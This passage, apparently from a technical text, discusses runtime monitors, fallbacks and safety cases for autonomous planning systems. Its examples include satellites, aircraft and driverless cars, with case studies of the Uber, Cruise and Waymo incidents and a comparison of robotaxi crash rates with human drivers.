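A monitor can respond only to what it measures. If the driverless vehicle's sensor sees 15 metres ahead, no switching rule can guarantee a stop from 10 m/s. The vehicle must stay below about 9.1 m/s, so the monitor must be able to limit its speed as well as apply its brakes. Auto GCAS relies on a terrain map, which doesn't show other aircraft, so it cannot prevent collisions in the air. Air Combat Command describes a second system for that hazard and plans to combine the two.

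Switching too early also creates risks. A monitor that checks ten times a second for eight hours a day makes 288,000 checks daily. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the vehicle makes a needless emergency stop about every three and a half days, and a vehicle behind might hit it. People may then turn the monitor off. The Air Force therefore required that Auto GCAS activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

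Tran and colleagues suggest comparing several readings to avoid false alarms. Hyperion's cover, for example, had one signal for whether it was open or closed and another for how far it had opened. Suppose each of two independent sensors gives a false alarm in 1% of safe cases and misses 1% of real dangers. If the monitor acts only when both report danger, false alarms fall to 0.01%, but missed dangers rise to about 2%. For a hazard that could destroy the machine, it may be better to act when either sensor reports danger and accept more stops.

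EO-1's engineers removed one constraint in July 2004 and another in January 2005, after the constraints had blocked transmissions or contacts. They had reasons in both cases, but each removal also took away a check. A team should record what a constraint protected against before deleting it, and find another safeguard if the hazard remains.

### Unsafe fallbacks and shared assumptions

The 17.5-metre rule assumes braking at 4 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 30 metres. If the fallback takes over at 17.5 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s even though the monitor and the switch work correctly. Switching at 30 metres on every road would be safe in both conditions, but on dry roads the vehicle would stop for many obstacles the planner could easily steer around. The monitor could adjust the distance to the road's grip, but its grip estimate would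 then need strong evidence too. Checking the fallback during operation does not help if the check uses the same wrong braking figure.

Several safeguards can also fail together. If four independent safeguards each miss one dangerous event in ten, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if a bad sensor reading defeats all four in one event out of 100, about 100 times as many get through. A fifth safeguard that uses the same sensor would make almost no difference.

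EO-1's protection against the Sun may have depended on a single reading, because the planner, executive and flight software all needed to know whether the covers were open. If so, all three checks could have failed when a cover jammed slightly open but registered as closed. NASA JPL calls the software's checks triple redundant, but a reviewer should count independent sources of information as well as layers of software. A temperature sensor or a separate Sun sensor would add more protection than another program that reads the same cover switch.

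### Nowhere safe to stop

Many machines can stop and wait. The lunar rover did this when ground control refused its request, which protected the connector but left the power unit off. At the simulated site, Earth stays below the horizon for 13.4 days once it sets, so a repair could be delayed by almost two weeks. If the unit powered essential heaters, waiting would be hazardous.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback may have to complete the flight. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) reports that in Colorado, the Autoland system activated itself and landed a twin-engine Beechcraft after the pilots reported losing cabin pressure. A fallback like this has to handle navigation, weather and other traffic, so it is far larger than a program that applies the brakes. Proving it safe may take as much work as proving the planner safe.

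For a spacecraft flying close to another, the fallback can instead be to do nothing and drift. Takubo and D'Amico (2026), in *Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models*, use a foundation model to choose manoeuvres for inspecting another spacecraft. An optimiser then calculates a path that should stay outside a safety zone around the target even if the inspecting spacecraft suddenly loses control.

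The optimiser found a path in about 90% of 500 simulated cases and failed to converge in the rest. If the spacecraft is already on a safe path, it can keep drifting while the software tries again. Operators should therefore make sure the spacecraft has a safe path to drift along before it begins its approach.

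## Making the safety case and keeping it valid in service

By the time a planning system is ready to field, its developers have hazard tables, model checks, test results, validator logs and records of the monitor's trials. They still have to show that this evidence is enough to conclude the system is safe. They usually do this with a safety case, the structured argument that UL 4600 requires for driverless vehicles. Any planner's developers can benefit from writing one, because they soon find out which of their claims lack evidence.

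### A safety case for the satellite

The top claim should include its own limits. For the satellite it could be: "Release 1 of the planning system is acceptably unlikely to destroy the satellite or its camera during three years in the present orbit, with requests of up to 20 targets." The argument then takes the hazards one at a time. This is the part about the open camera pointing at the Sun, with invented test results:

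| Claim | Evidence | Kind of support | Assumption | Doubt that could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The safety rules are right and complete | Hazard analysis and expert review | Engineering judgement | The analysts knew every way sunlight could reach the camera | The rules forbid the one turn that would save the camera if the cover jammed open |
| 2. The domain model enforces the rules | A search of every state the model can reach | Proof | Engineers translated the rules into logic correctly | The model has no state for a cover that is almost closed |
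| 3. No plan that breaks the model reaches the executive | A validator checks every plan, and rejected all 50 bad plans that testers planted | Engineering judgement | The validator reads the model correctly | The validator and the planner share a parser |
| 4. If no plan arrives in time, the satellite waits safely | 3,000 clean tests | Data | The tests resemble real requests | Scientists start asking for harder combinations |
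| 5. The satellite refuses a dangerous turn, whatever the plan contains | Tests on flight hardware with a separate Sun sensor | Data | The sensor and the cover switch fail independently | One electrical fault disables both |
| 6. The remaining risk is acceptable | The mission director's signed decision | Authority | The director has read the list of open doubts | The director signed to protect the launch date |

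The third column follows *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which separates proof, data, engineering judgement and decisions by people with authority. Only a proof settles a condition completely. Testing a validator can support the belief that it is sound, but does not prove it. If the validator rejects all 50 planted faults in a test, we can conclude only that it misses fewer than about 6% of faults like those.

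Claims 2 to 5 depend on claim 1, so a team with a month to spare should probably spend it on the hazard analysis, even though another thousand tests would look more impressive in the safety case.

Large safety cases need a diagram. Engineers often use Goal Structuring Notation, in which boxes for claims branch down to boxes for evidence, and assumptions appear at the side. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of SMIRK, an automotive system whose developers combined such a diagram with a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. The monitor checks the assumption that inputs in service resemble the training data, which would otherwise go unchecked.

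### The SACE method

A team can base this structure on *The Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, free guidance from the University of York. It describes a safety process for the whole system and its surroundings, with a matching pattern of argument to fill in. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) issued the current version in July.

The first edition (2022) has eight stages. The team defines the operating context, finds hazardous scenarios within it, and decides how the system should stay safe in each. It then derives detailed requirements, justifies the design, and deals with failures that the design could introduce. The last two stages cover operation outside the intended context and verification of the whole system.

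The stage on leaving the context is the most useful one for a planner. On the satellite, the team would have to explain how the software detects that the cover is neither open nor closed, what it does next, and how it returns to normal planning. A team that had tested its planner only on well-formed problems could not explain this. But SACE does not specify how good a planner must be, and someone could fill in every pattern with weak evidence.

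### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because its writers assumed an aircraft with decades of service was safe. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people tend to find support for a conclusion when they look for it.

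*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, accepts that this bias is a natural concern when people are "building a case to support the system". Outside reviewers help, but they usually visit only occasionally and near the end. Bloomfield and Rushby want the team itself to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate, and to record each one with its answer. They also propose a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. For the satellite, someone would be assigned to argue that the planner will burn out the camera.

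A team can do three things with a defeater, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains. Take the doubt about a cover that stops just short of closed:

- Defeat it: tests in the cold show that the cover always closes fully.
- Mitigate it: engineers add a light sensor behind the cover and forbid turns while it detects light.
- Accept it: the doubt stays in the case as a residual risk, which someone must agree to take.

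Assurance 2.0 also involves judging how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim. One measure is the ratio P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*), which compares how likely the evidence *E* is if the claim *C* is true with how likely it is if *C* is false. Suppose the team is 90% sure that the domain model enforces the rule about the cover. A validator that uses the same model will pass the planner's plans whether or not the rule is there, so the ratio is 1, and after a thousand passes the team should still be 90% sure. If a separate search of the model would catch a missing rule nine times in ten, the ratio for a clean search is 10, and the team can be about 99% sure.

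This is a good but incomplete answer to the critics. The people who want the system to pass may also choose which doubts to write down, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that finding defeaters is laborious and depends on analysts prone to the same bias. Bloomfield and Rushby also give no threshold for enough evidence, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports their view that no single measurement can capture confidence. The record of doubts is still worth having, mostly because an outsider can read it and see what is missing. A customer should pay for the countercase separately and give the job to someone who gains nothing if the system goes into service.

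### What failure-free hours can prove

Many suppliers would rather point to a long record without accidents. If a system fails at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). A clean run rules out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have made it less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives the highest rate not ruled out, *λ* = ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which is the rule used earlier for clean tests.

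Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour therefore takes about 3 billion hours of testing. One machine running day and night would need 342,000 years, and 10,000 machines would need 34. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993 and concluded that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it.

They also showed that adding a monitor does not avoid the testing problem. Suppose a planner produces a dangerous plan once in 10,000 hours and a monitor misses one such plan in 100,000. Testing can confirm each figure, and multiplying them gives one accident in a billion hours. But the multiplication is valid only if the planner and the monitor fail independently, and showing that they almost never fail together takes as much testing as measuring the accident rate directly. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard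 cases. When John Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written separately to one specification, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the limit another way, also in 1993. Someone who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it roughly even odds of surviving another 1,000.

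The numbers are smaller for cars but still large. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The death rate for human drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, a single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

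### What prior evidence and simulation can save

These calculations assume the team knows nothing else about the system. Suppose instead that proofs and reviews justify 90% confidence that a planner has no dangerous fault. If any such fault would spoil one plan in 1,000, then after 5,000 clean plans the chance that the planner has one falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. If the fault would spoil only one plan in a million, the chance is still almost 10% after the same 5,000 plans.

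In the second case, reaching 95% confidence takes about 750,000 clean plans, compared with 3 million without the prior evidence. That reduction is useful, but a claim of one in a billion needs a reduction by a factor of thousands. The 90% is also somebody's judgement, and the only way to check it is more testing.

Simulation saves more testing time because it runs faster than the real machine and testers can start each run in a dangerous situation, as the analysts of ACAS X did. If such situations arise once in 10,000 hours, a million simulated encounters represent 10 billion hours of operation. However, simulations cover only the dangers that someone built into the simulator, and model errors still appeared on EO-1 in orbit after years of simulated operations.

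So a very strong safety claim has to rest mainly on the design: a small monitor that people can verify, a check on each plan, and a fallback. Operating data can then test the assumptions behind that design. This takes far less time than testing the claim directly, because the relevant events are common. If the safety case assumes that the monitor steps in three times a month and it steps in 30 times, the team knows within weeks that something in the case is wrong.

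### Changes that void evidence

Each piece of evidence in a safety case applies to a particular version of the software in a particular setting. A change to either can invalidate the part of the case that took longest to build, though some changes leave most of the case valid.

| Change | Evidence it voids | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| An edited condition or duration in the domain model | Searches of the model; tests that involve that condition; estimates of how often planning runs out of time | Tests of the engine's code; proof that the validator is correct |
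| New kinds of goal, or larger requests | Planning-time tests; searches made for particular goals | The validator's check on each plan |
| A new release of the planner | Failure rates and planning times from the old release | Checks of the domain model; the validator and the monitor |
| A new setting, such as a lower orbit | The hazard analysis; measured durations; the operating record | Proofs about the code, if their assumptions still hold |
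| A slower processor or a new executive | Timing tests; tests of execution | Checks of the domain model |
| A changed monitor or fallback | Any claim that relied on it to stop a bad plan | Tests of the planner by itself |

Operating conditions can also change while the software stays the same. The satellite's cover may close more slowly as its motor ages, until the 20 seconds allowed in the model is no longer enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that such changes are hard to recognise in complex environments, so operators need monitoring designed to detect them. For the satellite, this could be as simple as a weekly chart of closing times, with a limit at which planning stops.

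*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes research in which operational monitoring automatically triggers a new safety evaluation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes safety cases in which evidence from operation can strengthen or invalidate a claim. Both approaches depend on recording the software versions, model version and assumptions behind each item of evidence. A team with these records can search for everything that relied on the 20-second figure, rather than having to repeat all its tests or guess what is affected.

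To choose what to test again, a team could work in this order:

1. Rerun everything cheap, including the static checks, the search for unsafe plans and every test that has ever failed.
2. Rerun the tests that exercise the changed condition, using the oracle's record of which constraints each plan involved.
3. Give old and new versions the same past requests. The plans may differ harmlessly, so compare safety margins, planning times and dropped goals instead of the exact steps.
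4. Test whatever uses the output of the changed part, even if nobody has edited it.
5. Add a random sample from the full test suite, because the notes about what depends on what will contain mistakes.

Sometimes a fix isn't worth the retesting it requires. Remote Agent's managers decided this was true of its patch and didn't send it to the spacecraft, though that choice is easier for a two-day experiment than for a fleet of cars.

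### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The best public records of planning decisions that went wrong come from driverless vehicles. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was more than 100 metres away. At 43 mph, firm braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 26 metres.

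The software classified Herzberg variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her tracking history, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Braking hard immediately would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 15 mph.

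Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software drove. It relied on the human operator to handle emergencies, but the operator was looking at a phone. A hazard analysis should have caught the missing requirement about pedestrians. Uber also needed evidence that an operator who had watched the car drive itself for hours would still react in time. The NTSB mainly blamed the operator's inattention, but also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators.

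Arizona suspended Uber's testing. Uber removed the one-second delay, kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, left the Volvo's automatic braking on, and put two people in each car. It sold the self-driving business in 2020.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over, which it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about six metres.

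The Cruise car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and lost track of the pedestrian, who was under the car. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor scrape only if nobody is underneath or against the vehicle, and the car moved without confirming this. The guard on the simulated lunar rover had a similar weakness. Cruise needed to test the fallback starting from the aftermath of a real collision, with bad sensor data.

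California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after this kind of crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, imposed a consent order in 2024 because Cruise had not fully reported what happened. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis that December. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were each enough to reduce public confidence and close a programme.

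### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. From September 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove past it while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, describes the cause. Waymo's software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025 the company released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the unchanged feature sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus and made it proceed. A team that retested only the prediction software could have found it more accurate than before and still missed the fault.

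The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, its engineers found the cause in October, and all affected cars had a fix by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. NHTSA, which opened an investigation in October, estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which works out to about one citation per 1.5 million miles. By the rule of three, ordinary test driving would need about 4.5 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that rare at least once. Simulating a school bus tests for the fault directly, so the choice of scenarios matters more than the mileage.

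School officials in Austin had asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether the company would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus. The software fix could not have prevented this, because the car was acting on the assistant's answer. Waymo had removed one cause of the violations, but parents care about the broader claim that the car will wait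 for the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports the agency's statement that most incidents happened after the fix was complete. It also reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure already appeared in Topka's message before the recall, so it probably leaves out later cases. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March, which is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays.

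Waymo handled two other planning faults in 2026 by restricting where its cars could drive. After finding that they might enter standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. According to another NHTSA recall notice, it restricted freeway driving when its cars risked entering closed construction zones there. Restricting operation is often the best first response to a planning fault because it keeps the machine out of situations where the safety evidence has failed, and it is less risky than a hurried patch.

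### How crash rates compare with human drivers

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash much less often than people do. The most independent comparison is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 200 over that distance. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a third, based on insurance claims.

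| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
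| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for property damage | 88% fewer |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% fewer |

Three methods with different weaknesses all find that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, by more than chance can explain. The exact size of the difference is less certain because the human baseline is hard to measure. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts them at 6.71. Waymo's figure adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do better by 76% against Teoh and colleagues' baseline and by 90% against Waymo's.

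The totals also hide differences between crash types, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of types instead of the overall rate. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes are only 48% below it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front and that other drivers often hit them from behind. Those drivers may well be at fault, but a reviewer should still check whether the planner brakes unexpectedly.

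About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. The human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, so they are a fair measure of today's roads but a low standard for a machine. Neither comparison covers freeways, and Waymo says its cities have had little snow. Waymo's record can't be applied to other companies, which do not publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their rates.

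Waymo's total mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million, but the company says it still has too few miles to compare deaths. It also pools the miles from all its software releases, and a planner can change a great deal between releases. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. To show that it does better, a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take seven weeks at the fleet's late-2025 pace. A company that updates its planner more often than that never collects enough miles on any single release, and has to rely on the tests it ran beforehand.

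Public monitoring has not kept up either. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and then read the descriptions, a method they say is unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the current system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

The fault behind the school-bus recall would not have appeared in even a perfect crash database, because no car hit anyone. To find such faults early, an operator has to count rule violations as well as crashes, starting with the rules its safety case depends on.
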